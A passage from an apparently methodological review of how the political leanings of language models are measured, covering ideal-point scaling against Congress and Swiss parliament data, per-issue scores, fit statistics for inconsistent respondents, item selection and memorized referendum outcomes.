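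The two scores also differ in precision. The test's weights are secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed them by submitting sets of answers and recording the results. Random answers give the economic score a variance of 3.91 and the social score a variance of 1.54. A model that answers erratically would therefore have a standard deviation about 1.6 times as large on the economic axis as on the social axis, whatever its views on economics.

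An estimated axis shows that its items go together among the people who answered them, but researchers have to work out afterwards what the axis means. In two dimensions this is harder than choosing which end is the left, because rotating the whole map changes no predictions. By convention, researchers usually align one axis with the largest division and place the other at right angles to it. The second axis then captures whatever variation remains, which may not correspond to any familiar political subject.

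### The second dimension in the congressional scaling

Aldahoul and colleagues interpret their second dimension as civil rights and social justice. In the first version of their paper, which covered 31 models and one Congress, the median model was more liberal on this dimension than 86% of congressional Democrats. Even the most conservative model, Llama 3.2 1B, was more liberal than 66% of Republicans. The revised version covers 42 models and ten Congresses, and again concludes that models are moderate on partisan issues but liberal on civil rights.

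The revised text is inconsistent about which end is liberal. It describes the positive end as conservative and the far negative end as mostly Democratic. It then places most models "well above the Republican distribution", which should make them extremely conservative, but calls that position liberal. Both versions describe the two ends the same way, so the axis may have flipped when the researchers re-estimated it. Alternatively, the models may really be at the conservative end, in which case the conclusion is wrong. Checking the positions of a few legislators with well-known records on civil rights would show which end is liberal.

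The second dimension's name would be doubtful even with its direction settled. Aldrich and colleagues point out that civil rights votes now line up with the main dimension. Those votes are therefore an unlikely source of a separate dimension in Congresses since 2007. A better way to name the second dimension would be to read the bills that most strongly divide legislators along it.

The models' distance from legislators on the second dimension may also be partly an effect of the method. W-NOMINATE places everyone within a circle of radius 1, so a legislator at 0.9 on the main dimension can be at most 0.44 from zero on the second, while a model at 0 on the main dimension can be as far as 1 from zero on the second. And if the second dimension explains little about recent legislators' votes, the program can use it to fit the models' votes instead. The dimension might then mainly separate models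 from people, for instance by how often they vote yes. Projecting the models onto two dimensions estimated from the legislators' votes alone would test this.

The second dimension suggests that models differ from legislators in a way the party axis doesn't capture. It is much weaker evidence that the difference concerns civil rights, or that the models are on the liberal side.

### Scores for each issue

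The survey's issue scores are easier to interpret because the questions in each scale share a subject. The scales also have clear reference points, with 0 marking the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. Aldahoul and colleagues report that about half of the models' positions are to the left of 0, and only about 3% are to the right of 1. In their scores for 2022, which cover 39 models, the lean varies greatly between issues.

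| Issue | Questions | Median voter | Models left of the average strong Democrat | Models right of the average strong Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 8 | 0.25 | 36 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 4 | 0.39 | 35 | 0 |
| Climate | 5 | 0.14 | 32 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 5 | 0.17 | 26 | 0 |
| Abortion | 6 | 0.26 | 17 | 3 |
| Police | 8 | 0.43 | 16 | 3 |
| Gun control | 6 | 0.33 | 4 | 5 |
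| Immigration | 4 | 0.44 | 2 | 1 |

On gun control, 20 of the 39 models are to the right of the median voter, although every model is on the Democratic side of the overall scale. Barmettler found similar unevenness in Switzerland, where models were significantly to the left of parliament in nine of 13 policy areas, but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and media.

A position to the left of the average strong Democrat is less extreme than it sounds, because strong Democrats disagree among themselves. Their average therefore lies some way from the end of the scale, and a respondent who gives the liberal answer to every question will normally be to the left of it. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have exactly the same score, −0.21, so they almost certainly gave the same four answers. Four answers can show which side a model takes but provide little information about how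 extreme its position is.

Short scales also make individual scores sensitive to single answers. On immigration, 33 models have a score of 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94. Each step probably represents one different answer. If so, a single answer can move a model by about half the distance between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. GLM 5 Turbo's immigration score of 1.92 is especially uncertain because that model's survey answers were so unreliable. The contrast between healthcare and gun control is more reliable because it appears in many models.

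### What structure the models' own answers have

The dimensions discussed so far came mostly from people. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for dimensions in models' answers alone. They gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires, on subjects from personality to well-being, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in these scores, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. Each score already summarizes a whole questionnaire, so the 47.1% is not comparable with the 32% for voters' individual answers.

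The questionnaires measure many different traits in people, but 32 of the 45 scores correlated at more than 0.5, positively or negatively, with this component. Plisiecki and colleagues link it partly to how readily a model claims inner experiences and partly to socially desirable answering. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated the questionnaire items on six properties, including these two. Their ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how the items correlated with the component, so most of its meaning remains unclear. The component also does not simply separate developers, since GPT-5.4 Pro was at one extreme and GPT-5.4 was near the middle.

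These questionnaires were not political, but political answers from models alone could have a similar structure. The main axis might separate models that readily state opinions from models that hold back, and a researcher could mistake it for a left-right axis. Assigning the models a role may reduce this problem. When Plisiecki and colleagues told them to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about items on imagery, inner speech and empathy.

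But asking a model to play a role can also put structure into its answers. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used the choices that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults made between pairs of policy proposals. They had models from three families make the same choices while playing each person, then placed the real and simulated people in a two-dimensional space. The variance of the simulated people's positions was only 0.4–10.5% of that of the real people's. This measures how well models imitate a population rather than what the models themselves favour.

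In Chile, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested how well these positions, combined with demographic details, predicted whether a person was on the left or the right. Accuracy was 67.4% for real people and up to 92.5% for simulated ones. The simulated population's apparently clearer left–right axis came from the prompt, which included each person's own placement on a left–right scale. When the prompt left this out, accuracy fell to 52–56%, slightly worse than always guessing the more common side.

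The direction of that axis was also unreliable. The prompt gave each person's placement as a number without explaining the scale. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the pattern of which proposals divided left from right in Chile correlated at −0.44 with the human pattern, as if the model had partly reversed the two ends. When the researchers labelled the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to +0.41. But agreement with the real people's individual choices improved by only 4.2 percentage points on average.

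Barmettler's models were also close together, although they were not imitating particular people. On the main Swiss axis, the 66 models varied less than members did within four of the six parties. When models differ this little on the human axis, a scale built from models alone will probably reflect other differences. This is another reason to estimate the axis from people.

### One number or a profile

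One score is enough when it predicts a model's individual answers nearly as well as several scores would. GPT-4o probably comes close to meeting this condition on the 2022 survey. Its scores on the eight issues run from −0.52 on police to 0.00 on immigration, so an overall score on the left describes it fairly well.

Separate scores for each issue describe Claude 4.6 Sonnet much better than a single average does. Its scores range from −0.24 on government spending to 1.05 on gun control, and it is far from the median voter on both issues. Yet its average score of 0.34 is almost the same as the median voter's 0.30.

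The number of dimensions needed also depends on the purpose. An overall score is adequate for comparing the average lean of many models, but someone who wants to know how a chatbot will handle questions about gun laws needs its score on gun control. For an experiment on persuasion, Aldahoul and colleagues chose models separately for each topic, using GLM 5 Turbo as a conservative model on immigration and a liberal one on policing.

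With a profile, a researcher may have no median voter to use as a benchmark. A single dimension always has one, but Aldrich and colleagues point out that even a slight departure from one dimension removes this guarantee. Each of the eight issue scales still has its own median, but a model that matched all eight medians might combine positions that few voters hold together.

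## Telling a centrist from an inconsistent respondent

A score near the middle, like Claude 4.6 Sonnet's, can come from a consistent centrist, a respondent with strong views on both sides, or one that answers at random.

The earlier example with five votes shows that an estimate can completely hide the difference between a centrist and an inconsistent respondent. Yes was always the conservative vote, and the language model voted yes on the first two items. Suppose a second model also votes yes twice, but on the third and fourth items.

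| Cutpoint | First language model | Second language model | Probability of a yes at −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | yes | no | 0.60 |
| 0 | no | yes | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | no | yes | 0.17 |
| 1 | no | no | 0.07 |

The voting formula places both language models at about −0.30, with a standard error of 0.55. But the second model rejects the two mildest conservative proposals and accepts two stronger ones, which makes little sense for a centrist. The log-likelihood (the natural logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern of answers) is −1.43 for the first model and −5.43 for the second, so the second pattern is e⁴, or about 55, times less likely.

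The odd votes multiply the likelihood by the same factor at every position on the line, which lowers the curve without changing its shape. The peak keeps its position and width, so a program that reports only a position and a standard error gives identical results for the two respondents.

### The dispute over moderate voters

Political scientists disagree about whether American voters who score in the middle of the scale are mostly centrists or inconsistent respondents. Broockman (2016), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argued that citizens' ideology scores measure how consistently their preferred policies fall on the same side across issues, and that researchers misread the scores when they treat them as summaries of the policies people want. Someone who wants very liberal policies on half the issues and very conservative ones on the other half gets a middling score.

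Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to separate the kinds of apparent moderate by their patterns of answers. Suppose three questions run from the one with the fewest conservative answers to the one with the most. Without noise, anyone who gives the conservative answer to the first question should also give it to the other two. Only four of the eight possible patterns obey this rule, and two of those four belong to people near the centre. Real answers are noisier, so the researchers used a statistical model with three types of respondent:

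- Spatial respondents follow the usual voting formula.
- Idiosyncratic respondents hold real views that don't follow the left–right scale. In the statistical model, they all have the same probability of saying yes to a given question.
- Inattentive respondents say yes to every question with a probability of one half.

The program compares how well each type explains a person's answers. In the five-item example, a coin-tosser has a 1 in 32 chance (0.031) of producing any particular pattern. At each language model's best-fitting position, the voting formula gives the first model's votes a likelihood of 0.24, nearly eight times the coin-tosser's, and the second model's votes a likelihood of 0.0044, about a seventh of the coin-tosser's. Fowler and colleagues average the spatial likelihood over all positions instead of using the best one, and they need at least 20 questions per person for reliable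 results.

Their data covered 285,485 people surveyed from 2010 to 2018. They estimated that 72.8% were spatial, 20.7% idiosyncratic and 6.5% inattentive. The spatial share was much lower near the middle of the scale, though still above half at most positions. They concluded that many apparent moderates really hold centrist views.

*Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale 2025), a reply to the paper of the same title, showed that the classification favours the spatial type. Spatial respondents can be anywhere along a line, but all idiosyncratic respondents share one set of probabilities, which amounts to a single point. Suppose some voters are liberal on economics and conservative on social issues, and others are the reverse. The single point can represent only one of these groups. The program then tends to class the other group as spatial and put it near the centre because its answers are mixed.

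A simulation tested how much this matters, using three groups of 5,000 people. The first group's views in 15 policy areas were completely unrelated, while the other two groups' views followed ideology partly or entirely. The method classified three-quarters of the first group as spatial. It also labelled about twice as many of them "moderates" as in either other group, although all three groups held moderate views on individual issues equally often.

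The reply seriously weakens the 72.8% figure, but it doesn't show how many voters are centrists. Fowler and colleagues have some more direct evidence from a survey that asked whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15 an hour. Rejecting both is a middle position, and spatial respondents with moderate scores were the most likely to take it, as the centrist interpretation predicts. However, Broockman and Lauderdale report that in Broockman's 2016 research, on the typical issue, only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than both parties' positions. Voters with mixed views were no more likely to support such a policy than consistent liberals or conservatives.

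The minimum-wage questions are useful because they have cutpoints on both sides of a moderate position. A single yes-or-no question can't identify a moderate, since it puts everyone on one side of the cutpoint together. Broockman and Lauderdale therefore recommend offering moderate options or asking several questions about the same issue. They also recommend asking the same people again later, which makes it possible to split each answer into three parts:

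Answer = ideology + lasting personal deviation + temporary variation

A conservative who supports abortion rights in one survey may have misread the question, but one who does so in every survey probably means it. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan used repeated surveys in 2018 to make this distinction. According to the reply, they estimated that ideology accounts for only about a quarter of the stable variation in people's opinions. Most of the rest would then be lasting views on particular issues, which a left–right score leaves out.

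### What the variance of the answers measures

Aldahoul and colleagues cite both sides of this dispute and argue that language models look moderate for the same reason that many voters do, because strongly partisan positions offset each other. To measure inconsistency, they code each conservative survey answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculate the variance of a respondent's answers. Since every answer squared equals 1, the variance v is 1 minus the square of the average answer. The share of answers on the more common side is therefore:

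Larger share = (1 + √(1 − v))/2

For example, before it was trained as a chatbot, Llama 3.1 70B gave 26% conservative answers and had a variance of 0.77. The formula gives a split of 74 to 26. The next table converts the paper's main results the same way.

| Respondents | Items | Variance | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (mean) | Survey | 0.60 | 82 to 18 |
| Strong partisans (mean) | Survey | 0.61 | 81 to 19 |
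| Median voter | Survey | 0.79 | 73 to 27 |
| Members of Congress (median) | Bills | 0.19 | 95 to 5 |
| Language models (median) | Bills | 0.66 | 79 to 21 |
| Justices (median) | Court cases | 0.30 | 92 to 8 |
| Language models (median) | Court cases | 0.99 | 55 to 45 |

Aldahoul and colleagues describe the language models' votes on both bills and cases as split essentially evenly between the two parties' positions. That is nearly true of the cases, but the bills split 79 to 21. Votes cast by coin toss on 1,221 bills would rarely split more unevenly than 53 to 47. The variance doesn't show which side has the 79%, and the imbalance may not be political. If Republican majorities supported most of the bills, for instance, a language model that tends to vote yes would usually match them.

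The comparison with people is also unreliable on bills and cases, because people and language models are coded differently. A person gets +1 for voting with the majority of their own party and −1 for voting against it, while a model gets +1 for matching the Republican majority and −1 for matching the Democratic one. The description doesn't specify the model's code when both majorities vote the same way, but a figure caption refers only to matching the Republicans.

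If that caption is accurate, the coding alone could create a large gap. A Democrat who votes with her party on every bill, in a Congress where the two majorities agree on half of them, would have a variance of 0 under the coding for people but 1 under the coding for language models, because she matches the Republicans half the time. Coding everyone the same way and using only votes on which the parties disagreed would remove this problem.

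Even with identical coding, the variance would not measure the relevant kind of inconsistency. It depends only on how many answers fall on each side, so both language models in the five-item example have a variance of 0.96. A perfectly consistent centrist can have a variance of 1 if half the cutpoints lie on each side of their position. A low variance shows only that the respondent is to one side of most cutpoints.

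The survey figure of 0.60 therefore adds little to the finding that the language models lean strongly to one side. It also doesn't support the claim early in the paper that their inconsistency clusters around that of the median voter, since the average language model is level with strong partisans. The scores for separate issues are much better evidence of offsetting positions. Claude 4.6 Sonnet matches the average strong Republican on guns but is to the left of the average strong Democrat on spending, which would be unlikely for a consistent centrist.

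The same problem affects a result about training. Before chatbot training, Qwen 2.5 7B gave 46% conservative answers and had a variance of 1.00. Afterwards, it gave 20% conservative answers and had a variance of 0.63. Any change from a nearly even split to about 80 to 20 reduces the variance by this much, even if the remaining conservative answers are scattered at random. The fall in variance is therefore not separate evidence of coherence, although Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the training made the model's positions more coherent as well as more liberal.

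### Why the standard error doesn't help

Aldahoul and colleagues confirm their survey result with a second measure. They fit an item response model to the same 46 questions and divide one by the standard error of each respondent's position, treating higher values as more inconsistent. Strong partisans score about 4.5, weak partisans 5.4 and the median voter 5.6.

One divided by the standard error ordinarily measures precision. When the items' properties are known, it depends on them and on the respondent's estimated position, but not on whether the answers form a sensible pattern. The two language models in the example both score 1/0.55, or about 1.8. A respondent at 2, far to the right of most of the cutpoints, would score only about 0.8.

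In a logistic model with two parameters per item, the answers affect the estimate only through the total discrimination of the items that received a yes. With or without a prior, two respondents who answer the same questions and have the same total therefore get the same position and the same standard error, even if they said yes to different ones.

Aldahoul and colleagues note that the questions provide the most information in the dense middle of the scale. This explains why the median voter scores higher than strong partisans, even if they are equally consistent. The researchers also describe the language models with the lowest values as well located, although a low value means that the position is less certain. The two measures agree because both depend on how far a respondent is from the middle of the questions, so the second doesn't confirm that the first measures inconsistency.

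### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures whether a respondent's answers make sense for someone at the estimated position. A common version compares the log-likelihood with the value that the voting formula predicts for a respondent at that position:

Fit = (actual log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood)/standard deviation

At an ideal point of −0.30, the expected log-likelihood for the five items is −2.53, with a standard deviation of 1.11. The first language model scores +1.0, so its votes are slightly more orderly than expected. The second scores −2.6, a clear warning that its votes may be inconsistent.

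With so few items, these scores only roughly follow a bell curve, but the exact probabilities are easy to calculate. Ten different patterns contain two yes votes. Among respondents who follow the voting formula and vote yes twice, 56% would produce the first language model's pattern and only 1% the second's. About 2.6% would produce a pattern at least as unlikely under the formula as the second model's. Among coin-tossers who vote yes twice, 40% would produce one of those unlikely patterns.

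The test would therefore miss most respondents who answer at random when there are only five items, but it becomes much more powerful with dozens. Aldahoul and colleagues could run it on answers they already have. They would need to estimate the cutpoints and discriminations from people's answers alone, because including language models that share the same odd pattern could shift those estimates and make the pattern look more normal.

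A bad fit can mean that a language model answers at random, has a strong habit of saying yes, or combines liberal views on spending with conservative views on guns. The answers that fit badly can help distinguish these explanations. If they are nearly all yeses, the habit of saying yes is the likely cause. If they are mostly in one policy area, the language model probably has a distinct position there.

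Asking the questions again also helps, as in the repeated surveys of voters. Rewording each question and shuffling its options is a better substitute for a second survey than repeating an identical prompt, which at a temperature of zero would make even arbitrary answers look like firm opinions. Deviations that persist after these changes are more likely to reflect the content of the question.

### Robust models and votes from both extremes

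Robust item response models reduce the influence of surprising votes. One simple version gives every vote a probability of at least 2%. If the ordinary formula gives a senator's vote a probability of 0.1%, this version makes it about 20 times more probable, so the vote shifts the senator's estimated position much less.

Seo and colleagues' adjustment for protest votes is closer to all or nothing. Their method imposes the same penalty for any adjustment, whatever its size, so it adjusts a vote only when the gap between the vote and the prediction exceeds a threshold. The adjustment then absorbs the whole gap, and the vote stops affecting the legislator's position.

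This works well for a respondent who usually votes predictably and occasionally rebels, but much less well for one who is erratic throughout. None of the second language model's five votes is very surprising by itself, since even the least likely had a probability of 17%. A robust method would probably keep them all and still report −0.30. A lower threshold for setting votes aside could make the estimate worse. Without the two noes on the left, the estimate would jump to about 0.90. Without the two yeses, every remaining vote would be a no and the estimate would go to minus infinity.

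Protest votes also suggest a different change, which is to let both extremes vote the same way. In May 2021 the House passed a bill to fund security at the Capitol by 213 votes to 212. Every Republican who voted opposed it, and so did three left-wing Democrats of the Squad, while the other three members of the group voted "present". In the usual formula, the probability of a yes can only rise or only fall from left to right. A curve with a peak removes this restriction:

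P(yes) = F(a − b(x − m)²)

Here m is the position where support is highest, a sets how high the peak is, and b sets how quickly support falls on either side. Suppose m is −0.5 and both a and b are 2. On the logistic curve, a voter at −0.5 says yes 88% of the time, while voters at −2 and 1 each say yes 8% of the time. A no then suggests that the voter is at one end or the other, and we need their other votes to tell which.

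Such a model can show that an apparent moderate is an extremist, but it doesn't identify respondents who answer at random. It also fits noise more easily, so researchers should estimate the curves from legislators, who far outnumber language models in the congressional data. The model would matter for language models only if some of them reject proposals from their own side as too weak. The one-word answers that Aldahoul and colleagues collected can't show whether any do.

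Neither kind of model can make up for questions that fail to separate moderate views from extreme ones. Researchers could instead ask a language model whether the minimum wage should be at least $5, $10, $15 and $20 an hour, in random order and in separate conversations. A moderate might answer yes to the first two and no to the others. Someone with an extreme view would give the same answer to all four. A language model that said yes to $5 and $15 but no to $10 and $20 would have no coherent position on the minimum wage.

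## Choosing the questions

Four questions about the minimum wage can show whether a language model has a coherent position on that issue, but they show nothing about its views on immigration or gun control. A test's designers have to choose which subjects to cover and which proposals represent them. With a fixed key, those choices directly affect the score. Estimated scoring corrects some of their effects but can make others worse.

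### Where the items come from

In the US House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely control which bills reach a vote, and they have little reason to schedule one that would split their own members. A scale built from roll calls therefore mostly reflects the disagreements that leaders were willing to put to a vote.

In many parliaments the voting record is also incomplete. Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues (2020), in *Roll-Call Vote Selection*, examined the rules of 145 legislative chambers. In 72% of them, members normally vote by voice, show of hands or some other method that leaves no public record of individual votes. Only 12% use roll calls for every vote. They also counted votes of every kind in 15 chambers without routine roll calls, most of which make it fairly easy to request one. Roll calls made up 12% of votes on average, and less than 1% in the five chambers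 where a single member can demand one.

To see how this affects ideal points, the team simulated legislatures in which members request a roll call when it will make their party look more united than the other. Votes that divide moderates rarely offer this advantage, so they usually went unrecorded, and the scaling program often gave many moderates the same position. In simulations with two real dimensions, one common rule for counting dimensions missed the second in 10 of 25 legislatures when the program had only the roll calls, and in 1 of 25 when it had every vote. More roll calls helped only if they made up a larger share of all votes.

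The missing votes matter for language models because many models fall between the parties. If every item has a discrimination of 2 and a cutpoint one unit from the centre, locating a moderate takes about 2.4 times as many votes as it would with cutpoints at the centre.

The simulation assumes that members request roll calls for one motive, but real members have others. Poole and Rosenthal called this kind of objection "logically correct but empirically irrelevant" for the US Congress, because they considered its roll calls varied enough. That defence is harder to apply to a parliament that records only one vote in eight.

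Publicity can also change how members vote. *Competing Logics of Roll Call Request in the European Parliament* reports that members of the Swiss lower house support more left-wing positions when their votes are visible. A language model has no voters to please, so it might appear slightly further right when compared with members' public votes than with their unrecorded ones.

Researchers can at least avoid adding a selection of their own. Chen and colleagues used every motion from a set period for this reason. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) estimated members' positions from a random sample of 1,000 votes in the Swiss lower house, which now records all its votes electronically. Neither approach includes proposals that never reached a vote.

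Designers of voting-advice questionnaires look for questions that parties disagree on. LSE's *Designing a VAA* (2014), a guide to building such tools, says that questions must distinguish between parties. Smartvote collects suggestions from the websites of government agencies, parties and interest groups, and from one to two years of media coverage. According to Smartvote's *Frequently asked questions*, the questionnaire then focuses on topics that divide many candidates and interest a wide audience. This is sensible for voters, but it removes proposals that every party supports, so Smartvote would probably not reveal that a language model rejects something all Swiss parties accept.

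The Political Compass propositions are mostly about general principles. The proposition that globalisation should serve humanity first is easy to agree with because it leaves out what this would cost and who would pay. Its creators have published little about how they chose or tried out the test's propositions, which include one about astrology.

### How the mix of subjects moves a score

Suppose a language model gives the left-wing answer to 90% of questions about welfare and 40% of questions about security. A fixed key scores each left-wing answer as −1 and each right-wing answer as +1, then averages them. The table compares this method with a one-dimensional scale estimated from people whose views on welfare and security are unrelated.

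| Questions in the test | Fixed key | Estimated scale |
|---|---|---|
| 15 on welfare, 5 on security | −0.55 | −0.80 |
| 5 on welfare, 15 on security | −0.05 | +0.20 |

The estimated scale follows whatever accounts for most of the variation in people's answers. If all the questions are equally good, the scale follows the subject with more questions, and the questions on the other subject get discriminations close to zero. Changing the mix of questions therefore moves the model twice as far on the estimated scale as it does with the fixed key.

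When parties are disciplined, views on the two subjects are closely correlated, so both sets of questions get similar weights and the estimated scale gives about the same result as the fixed key. The mix of questions hardly affects the position of a loyal party member, who is on the same side on both subjects, but it still changes the position of a model that combines left-wing views on welfare with right-wing views on security.

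Estimated cutpoints correct for unusually mild or extreme proposals, as the earlier example with two questionnaires showed, but no method can measure views on a subject the questionnaire leaves out. With 20 welfare questions and none on security, the model would score −0.80 either way, and nothing in the answers would reveal the gap. Barmettler had to leave out eight Smartvote questions that asked respondents to distribute a budget, because the format didn't suit the analysis. This removed some questions on public finances, where left and right often differ most.

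The choice of statements can substantially affect the results of voting advice applications. Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, simulated 500,000 sets of 36 statements with a random sample of Belgian voters and found that different sets favoured different parties.

*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) used Smartvote data to test how an adversary could manipulate voting advice. Changing settings such as the matching method changed a party's recommendation rate by up to 105%, while selecting questions in the party's favour could raise that rate by over 261%. An increase of that size would take a party from being recommended to 10% of users to more than 36%. These are worst cases, but they suggest that the choice of questions can matter more than the scoring method.

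### Smartvote and the Swiss referenda

Barmettler's study is the most direct test so far of whether a model's measured position depends on the items used. Each model received the Smartvote questions in German with background information and arguments for and against, while the main version of the referendum prompts contained only the short summary from the official voting booklet.

| | Smartvote | Referenda |
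|---|---|---|
| Language models | 66, eight of which were also in the referendum test | 8 |
| Items | 67 questions for the map, 75 in the full questionnaire | 48 proposals |
| Possible answers | Yes, rather yes, rather no, no | Yes, no |
| Compared with | 184 members' own answers | Recommendations of six parties |
| Average correlation between agreement and how far right a party is | −0.77 | +0.34 |
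| Social Democrats or Die Mitte | Social Democrats ahead by 4 points | Die Mitte ahead by 22 points |

Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referenda than on Smartvote. The drop was 33 points for the Greens and only 6 for the centre-right FDP. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, while Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals on both tests.

The correlation moved in the same direction for all eight models. If each direction were equally likely, this would happen with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008, which is the p-value Barmettler reports. On the referenda, no model's correlation was statistically significant, because each was calculated from only six parties. There is therefore stronger evidence that the peak on the left disappeared than that a new one appeared at the centre.

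The earlier finding that the Smartvote map didn't predict which side a model would favour in the referenda (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55) is inconclusive. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.8 to +0.6, and the models' positions on the map differed too little to predict much.

The two tests allow different numbers of answers, and this affects the agreement scores. Barmettler codes the four Smartvote answers as 100, 75, 25 and 0 and calculates:

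Agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference/100²)

A model that answers "rather yes" when a party answers "rather no" gets 75 for that question, but it would get 0 if only yes and no were available. Barmettler concludes that limiting the answers to yes and no can lower agreement but can't reverse the order of the parties.

The number of answer options can, in principle, change which party a model matches best. Suppose a model says yes to ten questions. A left-wing party says yes to six and rather no to four, while a centre party says rather yes to seven and no to three. The left-wing party matches the model better with four answer options (77.5 to 65.6), but the centre party does with two (70 to 60). In practice the four-point scale tends to favour centre parties, whose members give milder answers, so it probably isn't the cause of the shift. Recoding the Smartvote answers as yes or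 no would show whether it is.

Party recommendations are also a different benchmark from members' opinions. Like the Squad in Congress, a left-wing party may oppose a compromise because it doesn't go far enough. The comparison also leaves out votes on which a party gave no clear recommendation.

The title *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* suggests that models endorse left-wing principles but hesitate over real policies. However, many Smartvote questions are about specific policies too, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote questions also came with arguments for and against, which the main version of the referendum questions lacked. Adding the full booklet, with both sides' arguments, to the referendum questions left 81–96% of a model's votes unchanged.

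Barmettler also proposes a better explanation, which fits Grok and Mistral's model. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects more of the referendum proposals moves away from them.

### Votes that a model may remember

News reports about a referendum may be in a model's training data, so the model may recall the result instead of judging the proposal. In Barmettler's study, the share of each model's votes that matched the outcome ranged from 60.4% for Grok to 97.9% for GPT-5.4.

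The close votes are the most informative. In 13 of the referenda, the winning side had no more than 55% of the vote. The two models that matched outcomes best were each on the winning side in 12 of those 13. Someone who tossed a coin for each vote would do that well about once in 600 attempts. There is no obvious reason why a model that judged proposals on their merits would match narrow majorities so consistently, so it seems most likely that the models remembered the results.

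Barmettler checked whether models had memorized referendum results by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched 80% of the earlier outcomes and 75% of the later ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% of the earlier outcomes and 62.5% of the later ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the comparison included only eight later votes for each model. Both models also matched far fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4, so their answers were less likely to come from memorized results.

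A model that reproduced every vote outcome would agree most with whichever party most often backed the winning side, and in Switzerland that is probably a party near the centre. GPT-5.4 matched 47 of 48 outcomes, so its agreement with each party is almost the same as the electorate's. Memory could therefore explain the shift to the centre, although Barmettler argues that it couldn't, because knowing an outcome doesn't determine which party a model agrees with.

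Two of the eight models therefore probably relied on memory, and two others voted no almost regardless of the proposal. The study is still good evidence that a model's apparent position depends on the test, but weaker evidence that models hold centrist views on real decisions.

Congressional scales have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. A model instructed to act as a member of the House could copy one party's vote on a famous bill if it has memorized how each party voted. Researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation how the parties voted, then compare its position on the bills whose votes it has memorized with its position on the others.

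### Statements from an established survey

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, changed the statements but kept the scoring the same. Their 89 statements combine the Political Compass with the items on political leaning from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. Two members of the team labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 for left or right and 0.76 for economic or cultural, where 1 is perfect.

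Eleven models responded to three versions of each statement, one of them reversed, with ten different introductions. With three runs of each combination, this produced 88,110 responses. The team then calculated:

Bias towards a side = share of its statements the model agrees with − share it disagrees with

Overall score = (bias towards the right − bias towards the left)/2

The overall score runs from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, because its biases towards the two sides cancel. The formula also gives the set of left-wing statements and the set of right-wing statements equal weight, even if one set is larger. But it doesn't account for how extreme the statements are or which subjects they cover.

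No model was clearly on the right with either set of statements, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. Four models had significantly different scores on the two sets, and GPT-3.5 scored considerably further left on the Compass than on the survey. Because the team scored both sets in the same way, the difference must come from the choice of statements.

The two sets agreed better on the order of the models, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.60 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and the two sets put about 44 of them in the same order on cultural issues and about 47 on economic ones. The Compass may therefore be adequate for a rough ranking even if its distances are unreliable.

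The team's main example is less convincing. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Compass statement that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, and with a survey statement that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. Faulborn and colleagues treat these as opposite responses caused by the framing, but someone can consistently believe both. The Compass answer is also the more right-wing of the two, which is the reverse of GPT-3.5's overall result.

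The study also did not use people's answers to the survey, although having so many of them is the survey's greatest advantage. Those answers could supply each question's cutpoints and discrimination and show where the average person falls. Without them, a score of 0 means only that the model's responses to left-wing and right-wing statements balance out.

### Answers that a side's own supporters reject

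One item from the World Values Survey states that it is good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. The reversed version calls for a democratic leader accountable through elections. If a scoring key labels the original right-wing, support for elections counts as left-wing, although most conservatives in a democracy presumably support elections too.

Suppose 5% of left-wing voters and 20% of right-wing voters agree with a statement that a fixed scoring key labels as right-wing. The key then counts 80% of right-wing voters as giving the left-wing answer. In a 40-question test with ten such statements, a model that disagreed with all ten and split evenly on the other 30 would give 25 answers scored as left-wing, or 62.5%.

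Estimated scoring largely corrects this. If the average left-wing voter is at −1 and the average right-wing voter is at 1, the percentages imply a cutpoint of about 2.8, far to the right of both. A respondent who rejects the statement could be almost anywhere to the left of that point, so rejecting it has little effect on the estimate of their position.

Researchers who prefer a fixed key can keep only questions on which a sizeable share of each side's supporters, perhaps 30%, give the answer the key assigns to that side. This rule removes the questions that would reveal a model's fringe opinions, so it is better to keep those questions in a separate list and report the answers individually.

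### Unclear texts and old bills

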